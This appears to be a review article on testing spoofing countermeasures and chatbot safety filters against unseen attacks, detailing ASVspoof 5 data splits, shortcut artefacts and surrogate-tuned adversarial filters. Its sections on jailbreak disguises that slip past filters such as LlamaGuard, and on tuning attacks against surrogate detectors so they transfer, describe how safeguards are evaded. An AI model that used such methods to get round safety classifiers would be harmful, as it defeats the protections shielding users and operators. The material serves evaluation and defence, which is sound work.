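# Held-out evaluation of adversarial robustness in spoofing and content-safety detectors

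## Detectors, attacks and why development scores mislead

Held-out evaluation of adversarial robustness tests a detector on attacks that its developers did not have while building it. A detector here is any system that scores an input and then accepts it as genuine or harmless, or rejects it. Companies and researchers build detectors to catch cloned voices and fake faces, and to keep harmful requests away from chatbots. Attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working, but developers can train and tune only on the attacks they know about. The error rates they measure during development therefore tend to be too low, and held-out evaluation is meant to estimate by how much.

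### What a detector does

Consider a bank that lets customers log in by voice. A speaker verification system compares the caller's voice with a stored sample of the account holder's. A good clone of that voice may well pass the comparison, so the bank needs another system, which speech researchers call a countermeasure, to judge whether the speech is natural in the first place. In the classic design that Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, describe, the countermeasure contains one statistical model of natural speech and one of spoofed speech. It works out how probable the recording X is under each model and takes the difference of the logarithms:

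score(X) = log p(X | natural) − log p(X | spoofed)

A high score means the natural-speech model fits better. The operator picks a threshold, and the system accepts every recording that scores at or above it. Many newer countermeasures replace the two models with a neural network, but they still give each recording a single score, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

The other running example is a chatbot with a content-safety classifier that reads each request and blocks those it classes as harmful. Its genuine inputs are harmless requests, and its attacks are harmful ones, which users often reword or disguise to get past the filter (a "jailbreak"). Many such filters are themselves language models and output a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a score, so the operator gets whatever threshold training produced.

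Both systems can make two kinds of error. The *attack acceptance rate* is the share of attacks that a detector accepts, and the *genuine rejection rate* is the share of genuine inputs that it rejects. Raising the threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine inputs, so neither rate means much without the other. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal. For example, a detector with an EER of 5% accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 5% of genuine inputs at that threshold. The EER is useful for comparing detectors, though an operator may have no reason to use that threshold.

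A *detection cost* (DCF) takes account of which error hurts more:

DCF = β × genuine rejection rate + attack acceptance rate

The weight β depends on how serious each error is and how common attacks are. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024), the report on the fifth edition of a public challenge for countermeasures, assumes that 5% of inputs are attacks and that accepting an attack is ten times as serious as rejecting a genuine speaker. Genuine inputs are then 19 times as common as attacks, but each error on them counts a tenth as much, so β = 19/10 = 1.9. A detector that rejects 5% of genuine inputs and accepts 10% of attacks has a weighted error of 1.9 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.195, compared with 1 for a detector that accepts everything and 1.9 for one that rejects everything.

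The *minDCF* is the lowest detection cost over all thresholds. Calculating it requires the correct labels of the test inputs, so it describes what the detector could have achieved with a threshold chosen in hindsight. A bank has to fix its threshold in advance, so its detection cost will usually be higher.

The names of these errors are easy to confuse because they depend on what the detector is meant to detect. ASVspoof treats genuine speech as the thing to detect, so its "miss" is a rejected genuine input and its "false alarm" is an accepted attack. Work on chatbot filters tends to treat harmful prompts as the thing to detect. For example, Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, counts a harmful prompt that gets through as a false negative. The "attack success rate" common in that literature can measure something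 else. In the benchmark of *SoK* (2025), a study of jailbreak filters, an attack succeeds only if it gets past both the filter and the chatbot behind it. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when the filter misses many attacks, if the chatbot refuses most of those.

### How tuning on proxies inflates scores

Developers don't have future attacks to work with, so they use stand-ins, or *proxies*: attacks already in circulation, synthetic examples, or labels from another model. Scores on the proxies go up for several reasons, and only some of the improvement carries over to a new attack.

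One obvious reason development scores mislead is that detectors are trained on known attacks. A countermeasure trained on six speech synthesisers learns the traces those six leave, and a seventh may leave different ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar problem with chatbot filters. The filter LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. When the same prompts were disguised in three ways absent from the filter's training, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. With 100 prompts per condition, each figure could be off by up to about ten points, which is too little to explain the fall.

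Developers also choose between versions of a detector by their scores on known attacks, which makes the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and would each accept 10% of attacks in the long run. If developers test each one on 200 attacks, the measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the best of the twenty will show a rate of roughly 6% by luck alone. The best rate will be closer to 10% if the versions make the same mistakes.

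Worse, the detector that does best on familiar data may do worse than its rivals elsewhere. *HoliAntiSpoof* (2026) gives EERs for several countermeasures on data from ASVspoof 2019, the challenge's third edition, and on SpoofCeleb, which was not in their training data. On the 2019 data, RawNet2 had an EER of 6.6%, against 12.5% for a detector built on the speech model HuBERT. On SpoofCeleb, RawNet2 had the higher EER, at 31.2% against 27.0%. Even AASIST, the best of the conventional detectors on the 2019 data, went from 2.65% to 16.80%. SpoofCeleb differs in its recordings as well as its attacks, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar attacks. Still, a developer who used the 2019 scores to choose between RawNet2 and the HuBERT detector would have picked the one with more errors on SpoofCeleb.

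Thresholds have the same weakness. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for building countermeasures, includes two detectors whose scores were calibrated (rescaled to suit one fixed threshold) on the ASVspoof 5 development set. At that threshold, detection cost rose from 0.047 on development data to 0.224 on evaluation data for the better detector, and from 0.283 to 0.723 for the weaker one. The evaluation data also contained new attacks, so a misplaced threshold may explain only part of the rise.

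Detectors can also rely on quirks of a single dataset. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) counted 63 research teams in that year's challenge, whose data became a standard training set. Genuine recordings in that data have longer silences at the start and end than spoofed ones. Two years later, *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) pointed out the uneven distribution of silence and asked whether detectors had been relying on it. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained a small classifier on each of the twelve layers of the speech model WavLM, then trimmed the silence from the test recordings only. The EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer, even though the attacks were unchanged.

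*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of failure, called *shortcut learning*, from *domain shift*. Domain shift occurs, for example, when a telephone codec alters genuine and spoofed speech alike and makes nearly every detector somewhat worse. For a shortcut to occur, a feature incidental to faking must correlate with the label in the training data, and the detector's internal representation must encode that feature.

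Rubio and colleagues tested for shortcuts by adding four seconds of digital silence to the start of recordings. Added silence cannot erase the traces that a synthesiser leaves in the speech, so a detector that relies on those traces should score about the same as before. When they padded both genuine and spoofed recordings, one detector's detection cost rose more than 60-fold, from 0.004 to about 0.26. The multiple is so large partly because the starting cost was tiny. These figures use the 2019 challenge's cost weights, so they are not directly comparable with those above. A detector whose training had included trimmed recordings improved slightly under the same padding, but its cost started at 0.203, so removing the shortcut made performance on the familiar test much worse. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training set, which has the same imbalance, did not solve the problem, as the padding still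 raised the cost by about 15 times its starting value.

Public benchmarks can make chatbot filters look better than they are, as silence did for spoofing countermeasures, but the evidence is easy to misread. Young tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B and from 51.1% to 24.8% for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, with a margin of error of about 8 points on the new prompts. But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones, and both filters handle harmless prompts much better than harmful ones. A rough recount from Young's totals, using only harmful prompts, shows Qwen3Guard catching about 90% of the public ones and around a third of the new ones. LlamaGuard catches twenty-odd percent in both sets, so its apparent drop comes from the mix of prompts. The new prompts also used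 styles that Young expected to work as attacks, so Qwen3Guard's fall may reflect harder prompts as well as tuning to the benchmarks.

A hypothetical detector catches 99% of the attacks its developers know and 70% of new ones, and it rejects 5% of genuine inputs. It therefore accepts 1% of attacks in development and 30% of new attacks, and with β = 1.9 the cost rises from 0.105 to 0.395. If nine in ten attacks in a test set were familiar, the detector would catch 96.1% overall, which looks acceptable. But attackers choose their own mix, and once they find that a new attack works, they have little reason to keep using the old ones.

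### What the attacker knows

How much a new attack reveals about a detector depends on what feedback the attacker had while developing it. A *fixed attack* uses no feedback from any detector. For example, a fraudster clones a voice with off-the-shelf software, or a user pastes in a jailbreak from a forum. In a *surrogate-tuned attack*, the attacker cannot reach the real detector, so they adjust the attack until it gets past a stand-in, then try it on the real system in the hope that the two share weaknesses. Contributors to ASVspoof 5 tuned their attacks this way. In a *target-tuned attack*, often called an adaptive attack, the attacker tunes the attack on the detector under test.

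Security researchers also sort attackers by access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, but an attacker who can only send requests to a chatbot filter and see which ones it blocks can also tune an attack on that filter, though more slowly. A test report therefore has to state both the attacker's access and any tuning on the target.

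Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that tests against non-adaptive attacks are of "very limited utility". Researchers developed the existing attacks against existing defences, so those attacks may fail on a new defence for reasons that a determined opponent would work around. They add that withstanding white-box attackers implies withstanding black-box ones, but not the reverse. This is a strong argument against calling a detector secure because it stopped a batch of fixed attacks, but a weaker one against running such tests at all. A bank may reasonably want to know how its countermeasure fares against fraudsters who will never see it, and Carlini and colleagues accept that the purpose of a test should shape its method.

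### What a robustness estimate must specify

A *robustness estimate* gives a detector's failure rate against a given class of attackers and the uncertainty in that rate. Carlini and colleagues call the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a *threat model*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different threat models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort to the description of the attacker, since an attack that takes a minute of computing poses a different risk from one that takes a month.

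A usable estimate for the invented detector might be that fraudsters succeed 30% of the time at a threshold that rejects 5% of genuine callers, if they use commercial cloning software, have no access to the detector and get one attempt each. With 500 independent attempts, the 95% interval would be 26% to 34%. The estimate has to include the threshold because the bank could get almost any success rate by rejecting more customers. If it left out the attackers' access or effort, a reader could not tell whether a more patient attacker would do better. The interval reflects only chance variation in which attempts were sampled. It does not account for attacks that nobody tried, and the success rate of any particular attack is only a lower bound on that of the best possible attack.

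A held-out protocol is a set of rules that testers follow to try to produce such an estimate. They divide the data so that the test attacks, and preferably the speakers or sources behind the genuine inputs, do not appear in development. They may tune some attacks on surrogate detectors, so that the test includes attacks already optimised to evade detection. They keep the test labels and attack details from developers, and limit how often developers can submit a detector and how much they learn from each score. They fix the threshold and analysis method before anyone sees the results, and report the error rates with their uncertainty.

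## Separating development data from test data

Designing a held-out protocol starts with deciding which recordings and attacks to give developers and which to keep for the test. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that grew out of a 2013 conference session, shows how hard it is to separate the two cleanly. The organisers give research teams labelled training and development recordings. The teams build countermeasures and use them to score unlabelled test recordings. How new the test attacks were has varied a good deal between editions.

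### The early ASVspoof challenges

The first challenge, in 2015, covered synthetic speech and voice conversion, in which software turns one person's speech into another person's voice. Its test data contained 9,404 genuine and 184,000 spoofed recordings, according to *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how to score such challenges. The spoofed recordings came from ten attacks, five known from the development data and five unknown. The organisers ranked entries by their average EER across attacks, so known attacks counted for half of the result. A countermeasure with an EER of 0% on the known attacks and 10% on the unknown ones would have averaged 5%.

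The 2017 edition switched to replay attacks, in which the attacker plays a recording of the victim through a loudspeaker. The 2019 edition returned to synthetic and converted speech, with six attacks in the training set and thirteen in the test set. Its development set contained the same six attacks as its training set, so teams that used it to choose between versions of a countermeasure could not measure how well each version detected new attacks.

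*Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection* (Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes all thirteen test attacks of 2019 as unseen. That isn't quite right, because the same speech synthesiser, MaryTTS, produced both training attack A04 and test attack A16, according to Wang and colleagues, who built the database for the fifth edition.

*ASVspoof 2021* (Delgado, Evans and colleagues, 2021) supplied no new training or development data. For its telephone task, the organisers reused the attacks from the 2019 test but changed the channel by sending the recordings over telephone and internet-calling networks. The evaluation plan forbade teams to use the 2019 test recordings, so keeping the test attacks separate from development depended on teams following that rule.

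### The seven groups of speakers in ASVspoof 5

Most earlier editions of ASVspoof used studio recordings of about 100 speakers, which is too few to divide into many groups. ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, took its speech from LibriVox, a collection of public-domain books read aloud by volunteers. This gave the organisers more than 4,600 speakers, whom Wang and colleagues divided into seven non-overlapping groups.

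| Group | Speakers | Recordings | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack training 1 | 579 | about 50,000 genuine | Training the systems behind the training attacks |
| Attack training 2 | 581 | about 48,000 genuine | Training most of the systems behind the development and evaluation attacks |
| Surrogate development | 789 | about 32,000 genuine, 226,000 spoofed | Choosing between versions of the surrogate detectors |
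| Surrogate evaluation | 786 | about 32,000 genuine | Scoring attacks while their makers tune them |
| Training set | 400 | 18,797 genuine, 163,560 spoofed (8 attacks) | Training countermeasures |
| Development set | 785 | 31,334 genuine, 109,616 spoofed (8 attacks) | Choosing between countermeasures |
| Evaluation set | 737 | 138,688 genuine, 542,086 spoofed (16 attacks) | The test |

Challenge teams received only the last three groups. The barriers between the seven stop different leaks.

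LibriVox volunteers record at home with their own equipment, so each voice comes with a particular room and microphone. If a speaker appeared in both training and test, a countermeasure could accept that speaker's genuine recordings because they resembled the training data, even if it had learned nothing about synthetic speech. Kinnunen, Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues (2018) had a more direct leak in *A Spoofing Benchmark for the 2018 Voice Conversion Challenge*. They used a countermeasure to measure the flaws in converted voices, and discovered afterwards that some genuine recordings were in both the training and the test data. The overlap had made their EERs too low, so they removed it and published a corrected version in 2019, in which the overall conclusions still held. Two of them were ASVspoof organisers, so even experienced researchers can make this kind of mistake.

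The attack-training groups restrict what the attacker's software has to work with. A cloning system learns to produce speech from one group of speakers and then imitates somebody from another group, using only as much of the victim's speech as the scenario allows. Wang and colleagues set three levels:

- up to three recordings from the same session as the victim's stored sample, at most 30 seconds in total
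- three recordings from other sessions, about 30 seconds
- about 100 recordings from other sessions, about 20 minutes

If the victims had also been in the system's training data, the clones might have been better than a real fraudster could make, and the test would have overstated the threat.

There are two attack-training groups because systems trained on the same speech may share quirks, which a countermeasure could learn from the training attacks and then recognise in the test. The separation is only partial, though, because the development and evaluation attacks both come mostly from systems trained on the second group.

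The surrogate groups exist because contributors could tune their attacks on surrogate detectors before the test. The organisers trained these detectors on the training attacks, and Wang and colleagues note that the detectors had no access to the development or evaluation attacks. Contributors also measured their progress on a separate group of speakers. If they had used the genuine recordings from the evaluation set, they could have fitted their attacks to the 737 speakers in those recordings, and countermeasures would have seemed less effective than they would be against an attacker without them.

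Unlike in 2019, the development set has eight attacks that are not in the training set, so a team can check its countermeasure on new attacks before the final test. But choosing the version that scores best on those eight attacks makes its performance look better than it is, so the evaluation set needs its own attacks and has sixteen.

The organisers also encoded or compressed many of the evaluation recordings, genuine and spoofed alike, as a telephone network or media site would, but left the development set alone. A rise in errors from the development set to the evaluation set could therefore come from the attacks, the encoding or both. To let researchers separate these causes, Wang and colleagues made twelve versions of each recording in one fifth of the evaluation set, one without encoding and one for each of eleven encoding conditions. Each of the remaining recordings has only one version.

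This also means the evaluation set contains fewer distinct recordings than its size suggests. The organisers used at most 50 genuine recordings per speaker, so the 737 speakers supplied no more than 36,850. The other 100,000 or so genuine recordings must be additional encoded copies, and the 542,086 spoofed recordings presumably include many copies too.

### How new is a new attack?

No evaluation attack is identical to a training or development attack, but many are close variants of one. A21 and A22 are development attacks A09 and A10 with a different vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform. A26 is A16 with a denoiser applied to its training data and the source recording's background noise added back at the end. A20 and A23 are development attacks A12 and A09 with an adversarial filter, which alters the sound to raise a detector's score.

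Wang and colleagues tested two baseline countermeasures on all of these attacks, so each attack can be compared with its parent. The figures below are for AASIST, the better of the two. For the evaluation attacks, the figures cover only unencoded recordings, because the development set had no encoding.

| Development attack | EER | Evaluation attack | Change | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A09 | 7.14% | A21 | New vocoder | 6.63% |
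| A10 | 7.15% | A22 | New vocoder | 8.05% |
| A16 | 19.31% | A26 | Noise handling | 20.03% |
| A09 | 7.14% | A23 | Adversarial filter | 30.02% |
| A12 | 78.90% | A20 | Adversarial filter | 30.72% |

The three plain variants were about as hard to detect as their parents. A team could have predicted AASIST's error rates on them quite well from the development set, so they were barely new for this purpose. The filter had a much larger effect, roughly quadrupling the EER for A09. It made A12 easier to detect, perhaps because it left traces on speech that AASIST had been scoring as more natural than the genuine recordings.

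Other evaluation attacks have relatives too. A19 is a more sophisticated version of A12, and A28 uses the same architecture as A14 with different training data. A27 and A31 are A26 and A22 with filters added. By this count, nine of the sixteen evaluation attacks have a close relative in the development set. The other seven come from four underlying systems. A17 appears on its own and with two sets of filters, A25 appears with and without a filter, and the remaining two systems appear only on their own.

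Different attacks can also share components. All eight training attacks use the vocoder HiFi-GAN, and so do six of the nine unfiltered systems in the evaluation set. A countermeasure that has learned the traces of HiFi-GAN may therefore detect a new attack only because the vocoder is familiar. The training attacks are also less varied than eight separate designs would be, since A01 to A03 differ from one another only in the component that represents the speaker's voice, as do A04 to A06.

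A stricter test holds out a whole family of attacks. ASVspoof 5 does this to some extent. Its training attacks are all neural text-to-speech systems, so voice conversion appears only in the development and evaluation sets, as does unit selection, an older method that joins snippets of the victim's real speech. Adversarial filters appear only in the evaluation set.

The baseline results suggest that an attack family absent from training can be much harder to detect. AASIST had an EER of 1.18% on A14, a variant of a training attack, and 78.90% on A12, which uses unit selection. An EER above 50% means that AASIST mostly scored the spoofed recordings higher than the genuine ones. Two attacks are too few to show a trend, and A14 was a poor clone that also failed to fool speaker verification. RawNet2, the other baseline, had an EER of 21.43% on A14, so a variant of a training attack isn't easy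 for every detector.

In a more controlled comparison, Singh and colleagues trained three detectors on the 2019 data, removing two of the four text-to-speech attacks at a time, and tested them on the usual thirteen attacks. As a control, they kept all the attacks but halved the recordings from each text-to-speech attack, which left the same number of spoofed recordings as removing two attacks.

Compared with the control, removing A1 and A4 raised the EER from 5.45% to 23.98% for RawNet2, from 3.22% to 18.36% for AASIST, and from 0.70% to 17.81% for a detector built on the pretrained speech model XLS-R. Removing A2 and A3 instead had little effect on any of the three. Singh and colleagues conclude that A1 and A4 are especially influential, but for the XLS-R detector either one seems to have been enough, since its EER stayed at about 1.5% or below whenever at least one of them remained.

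A4 is the MaryTTS attack that reappears in the test as A16, so removing it from training also made one test attack new to the detector. That can't explain most of the rise, because A16 is only one of thirteen test attacks. A bigger limitation is that the experiment removed individual attacks and always kept both voice-conversion systems, so it gives only weak evidence about the effect of removing a whole family. Still, the same detector design, tested on the same recordings, had excellent or poor results depending on which two attacks were missing from its training. A held-out error rate therefore describes a particular combination of training and test attacks and may not carry over to another.

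Tests on variants can still be useful, because fraudsters update their software and a bank may well want to know whether its countermeasure will still work against the next version of a cloning tool. A21 is a reasonable stand-in for that situation, but a poor one for a fraudster who switches to a different method. Reporting results for each attack lets readers distinguish these cases, which a single pooled error rate combines.

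### Leaks through pretrained models

Many countermeasures now build on *speech foundation models*, large networks that learn general features of speech from huge collections of mostly unlabelled recordings. The seven groups cannot prevent leaks through these models, because the models' developers chose the training data long before the challenge. If that data included the genuine test recordings, or other recordings of the same people, the countermeasure might accept the test recordings more readily for that reason alone, and its genuine rejection rate would be too low.

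Speakers in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set could also have appeared in a model's training data, because several popular training collections come from LibriVox, as does the challenge data. One of them, LibriSpeech, was used to train many widely used foundation models. Wang and colleagues removed all LibriSpeech speakers from the evaluation set so that teams could use those models. The organisers kept the speakers shared with Libri-Light, another of these collections, and banned models trained on Libri-Light.

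The organisers also split the challenge into two conditions. In the *closed* condition, teams could train only on the official training set and use the development set for validation. The 2021 challenge had applied a similar rule to all teams, banning outside speech and externally trained models. In the *open* condition, teams could add outside speech and pretrained models if these shared no speakers or recordings with the evaluation set or with the data used to generate it.

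The closed condition is better for comparing methods because every team trains on the same speech. Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of the results, argue that it is unfair to compare systems that use foundation models with those that don't, or with those that use different ones. But they expect real attackers and defenders to draw on the same public data. A bank, for example, has no reason to avoid a good pretrained model, so the open condition is closer to what it would use.

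The best EER was 8.61% in the closed condition and 2.59% in the open one. Most of that gap probably reflects better features, but removing shared speakers doesn't remove every advantage. A model trained on LibriSpeech has still learned from recordings of volunteers reading books aloud at home, and the genuine test recordings are of the same kind.

 

The ban is also hard to enforce, because organisers can check a team's pretraining data only if the team says what it used. Wang and colleagues list 34 entries in the open condition, and 13 of them had no valid system description. The top seven all had one, so the missing descriptions don't cast much doubt on the leading results.

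An attack system's pretraining data can also include speakers from the evaluation set. Three evaluation attacks, A17, A28 and A29, use systems that other groups had trained on outside data. The training data for A17 included about 2,400 recordings of 12 people in the evaluation set, though not the recordings used in the test. Wang and colleagues disclose the overlap and treat it as a worst case, in which the attacker's software has already learned from the victim's voice. The overlap affects fewer than 2% of the speakers.

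They also checked whether this leak made the attack stronger. Against their speaker verification system, A17 produced an EER of 42.51% for the 12 overlapping speakers and 44.65% for the others, so there was no sign of an advantage. With only 12 people, the check could easily miss a small effect, and it measured how well the clones matched the victim's voice, not how well they evaded a countermeasure. Any advantage would make the test understate how well countermeasures perform.

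### Shortcut artefacts

Using different speakers and new attacks in the test data doesn't stop a countermeasure from learning shortcuts, such as the uneven silences in the 2019 data. Peak amplitude, the height of the loudest point in a recording, is another *shortcut artefact*. Some synthesisers scale every output to the same peak level, so a countermeasure could learn to reject recordings with that peak. It would then fail if an attacker changed the volume.

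Wang and colleagues looked for five such artefacts in ASVspoof 5 by using each one alone as a detector's score. An EER of 50% means that a simple threshold on that feature does no better than chance. Values far from 50% in either direction are a warning, because reversing a rule with an EER of 99% gives one with an EER of 1%. Wang and colleagues report EERs for three attacks before processing and for all the evaluation attacks together after processing.

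| Feature | A17 before | A21 before | A25 before | All attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak amplitude | 99.71% | 60.61% | 99.78% | 53.80% |
| Silence at start | 52.24% | 23.56% | 51.23% | 47.98% |
| Silence at end | 91.38% | 27.12% | 47.14% | 59.38% |
| Total duration | 49.82% | 27.50% | 49.70% | 49.89% |
| Average energy | 96.32% | 88.26% | 86.87% | 51.60% |

Before processing, peak amplitude alone would have separated A17 and A25 from genuine speech with an error rate below 0.3%.

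The organisers evened out these differences in three steps:

1. They scaled every recording, genuine or spoofed, to the same peak amplitude.
2. They cut the silence at each end at a random point, favouring quiet points.
3. They drew a random length between 4 and 10 seconds and kept a continuous stretch of that length.

They didn't adjust average energy separately, because the first three steps had already brought the two distributions close together. They also removed details such as book titles from the files.

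The processing clearly helped, but it may not have removed every shortcut. Classifying recordings by the length of the silence at the end still gave an EER of 59.38%, so reversing the rule would give an error rate of about 41%, somewhat better than chance. Pooling the attacks can also hide differences, since unusually long silences in one attack may offset unusually short ones in another. A single threshold misses differences in the shape of the distributions. Before processing, the silence at the start of A17 recordings was spread evenly over its range, unlike that of genuine speech. A neural network could have learned this difference, but a threshold gave an EER of only 52.24%.

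The organisers processed the development and evaluation sets but not the training set, to encourage teams to find methods that don't depend on shortcuts. A countermeasure that learns a shortcut from the training set should therefore do worse on the development set, where its developers can notice the problem.

Encoding could also have become a shortcut if it had affected only the spoofed recordings, which is one reason to apply it to genuine and spoofed recordings alike. But some of the encoders were neural networks, which can leave traces in genuine speech much like those of a vocoder. According to Wang and colleagues, some participants questioned what should count as spoofed speech. The challenge defines it as speech generated with text-to-speech or voice conversion, so a genuine recording remains genuine after neural compression, even though it may then contain the traces that countermeasures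 look for.

Taking all the speech from one source has a similar trade-off. When genuine and spoofed recordings both derive from LibriVox audiobooks, a countermeasure is less able to tell them apart by subject matter or recording conditions. But all seven groups then consist of people reading books aloud, so no way of dividing them can test how a countermeasure handles a nervous caller on a bad telephone line. Wang and colleagues later ran four of the five best open-condition entries on samples from other datasets. The entries had EERs between 3.3% and 4.4% on ASVspoof 5 speech and above 10% on nearly all the other datasets.

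## Tuning test attacks on surrogate detectors

A test attack can be new to a detector and still be easy to catch if nobody tried to make it hard to detect. People who build speech synthesisers mostly want natural-sounding output and have little reason to check whether it gets past a detector, but a fraudster has a strong reason to. Testers therefore want some attacks that have been tuned against a detector, and they have to choose which detector to use for the tuning.

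Attacks tuned on the detector under test would be the hardest for it to withstand, but real attackers seldom have access to it. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot access the defender's detector and use open-source ones instead. That assumption is reasonable for a bank that runs its detector on its own servers, but less so for a detector that anyone can buy or download.

A shared test also has to treat all entrants alike. The countermeasure track of ASVspoof 5 received more than 60 entries. Tuning attacks on each one would have taken a lot of work, and the scores would not have been comparable because every team would have faced a different test. With surrogates, contributors can finish the attacks before the entries exist, and every team gets the same recordings.

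In earlier editions of ASVspoof, the organisers checked only that the attacks could fool a speaker verification system. ASVspoof 5 was the first to let contributors tune their attacks against countermeasures as well.

### The ASVspoof 5 tuning loop

The contributors were specialists in speech synthesis and voice conversion. They never received the surrogate detectors themselves, only access through an online platform. Each round of tuning had four steps:

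1. The contributor generated up to 500 spoofed recordings and uploaded them.
2. The platform ran them through four surrogates, together with genuine recordings from the speakers set aside for this purpose. One surrogate was a speaker verification system, ECAPA-TDNN. The other three were countermeasures: AASIST, RawNet2 and LFCC-LCNN, a neural network that works on spectral features instead of the raw waveform.
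3. The contributor received an error rate for each surrogate and an automatic estimate of speech quality.
4. The contributor adjusted the attack system and decided whether to go another round.

Contributors made only modest use of the loop. Wang and colleagues show gains for three of five contributors, over up to seven rounds. They suggest that the resources needed for tuning discouraged contributors, and that it often isn't obvious how to change a synthesiser to raise a detector's error rate.

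Of the three contributors, only A11's chose the version that best evaded the countermeasures overall. A10's contributor saved versions of its system during training and kept the one that produced the highest speaker verification EER. A24's contributor changed how it trained the component that represents the speaker's voice, then also chose by speaker verification EER.

Some of the measured gain from tuning may be luck, as it is when developers pick the best-scoring of many detectors. Suppose a surrogate would accept 10% of recordings in the long run from each of seven versions of an attack. If each version were tested on 500 recordings, the best-scoring one would appear almost 2 percentage points better than average.

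The baseline AASIST detected all three attacks fairly well. On unencoded recordings, its EER was 7.15% for A10, 4.81% for A11 and 3.63% for A24, while several attacks with no reported gains from tuning had EERs above 10%. The untuned versions of the three attacks might have been even easier to detect, but the challenge data doesn't include them, so it gives no direct measure of the effect of tuning. A11 also shows the danger of tuning an attack for only one system. The baseline speaker verification system had an EER of 2.13% against it, only slightly higher than the 1.88% for impostors who made no attempt to imitate the victim.

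Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably estimate how heavily each contributor tuned their attacks. A robustness estimate should state the attacker's effort, but nobody can state it for most of these attacks.

### Seven attacks with adversarial filters

The organisers also included seven attacks with much heavier tuning. Each passes the output of an existing attack through an adversarial filter. The filters' makers had full access to the model they were tuning against, while the contributors in the loop saw only error rates. After tuning, the makers applied the filters to the test recordings without further changes.

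Three of the attacks (A18, A20 and A23) target the countermeasure AASIST, and another three (A27, A31 and A32) target the speaker verification system CAM++. A30 combines both kinds of filter.

The table gives the EERs of the two baseline countermeasures before and after filtering. "All" covers the whole evaluation set, most of which the organisers had encoded or compressed.

| Change | Filter's target | AASIST, all | AASIST, unencoded | RawNet2, all | RawNet2, unencoded |
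|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17 → A18 | Countermeasure | 16.44% → 50.02% | 8.30% → 52.24% | 22.58% → 57.64% | 14.48% → 53.24% |
| A09 → A23 | Countermeasure | – | 7.14% → 30.02% | – | 16.79% → 25.08% |
| A12 → A20 | Countermeasure | – | 78.90% → 30.72% | – | 78.86% → 48.54% |
| A17 → A30 | Both | 16.44% → 42.85% | 8.30% → 43.84% | 22.58% → 42.26% | 14.48% → 41.82% |
| A22 → A31 | Speaker verification | 17.63% → 27.48% | 8.05% → 24.12% | 24.50% → 33.22% | 18.72% → 32.39% |
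| A25 → A32 | Speaker verification | 21.01% → 19.50% | 9.76% → 15.98% | 29.78% → 29.78% | 20.48% → 29.58% |
| A26 → A27 | Speaker verification | 31.35% → 27.60% | 20.03% → 22.91% | 41.95% → 38.85% | 36.31% → 37.94% |

A18, which adds the filter to A17, had the largest effect. AASIST could usually tell A17 from genuine speech, but it did no better than chance on A18, and RawNet2 did slightly worse than chance. The filter also clearly worsened the results of the stronger closed-condition entries in the challenge.

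A09 and A12 come from the unencoded development set, so their rows leave out encoded recordings but still compare different speakers. Encoding therefore can't explain why A20 was easier to detect than A12.

The speaker verification filters have less consistent effects. Over all recordings, A32 was no harder than A25 for either countermeasure to detect, and slightly easier for AASIST. Wang and colleagues conclude that these filters generally fail to raise countermeasure error rates, except for A31. But without encoding, all three filters raised the EERs of both countermeasures. Encoding seems to hide this effect. It raised AASIST's EER by 15 points for A25 but by less than 5 for A32, which was already harder to detect without encoding.

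This side effect makes A18's results harder to interpret. A filter tuned only to fool speaker verification tripled AASIST's EER on unencoded A22 recordings, so some of A18's effect may come from any strong, unfamiliar distortion. An untuned filter of similar strength would have been a useful control. Still, the 44-point increase from A17 to A18 is far larger than the 3 to 16 points added by the speaker verification filters, so tuning on a countermeasure probably accounts for much of the rise.

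### How independent were the surrogates?

The results for AASIST and RawNet2 are weaker evidence of transfer than they look. Two of the three surrogate countermeasures had the same architectures as the public baselines, and all of them were trained on the same challenge training set. Wang and colleagues identify the target of the A18 filter by referring to the description of the baseline AASIST. They may mean only that the target had the same design, or that it was the baseline detector itself. If it was the baseline itself, AASIST's 50% would come from an attack tuned on the same detector it was tested against.

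The RawNet2 figures are the clearer test, because nobody tuned these filters on RawNet2. But the first stage of AASIST, which extracts features from the waveform, comes from RawNet2, so the attack transferred between two related designs trained on the same speech.

An attacker could realistically have had a surrogate similar to many of the entrants' detectors. Closed-condition teams had to use the same training set, and three of the top five entries in that condition included AASIST in some form. An attacker who guessed that a defender would use a popular open-source design would often have been right. In their 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues worry that the leading architectures are becoming alike, which would make such guesses easier.

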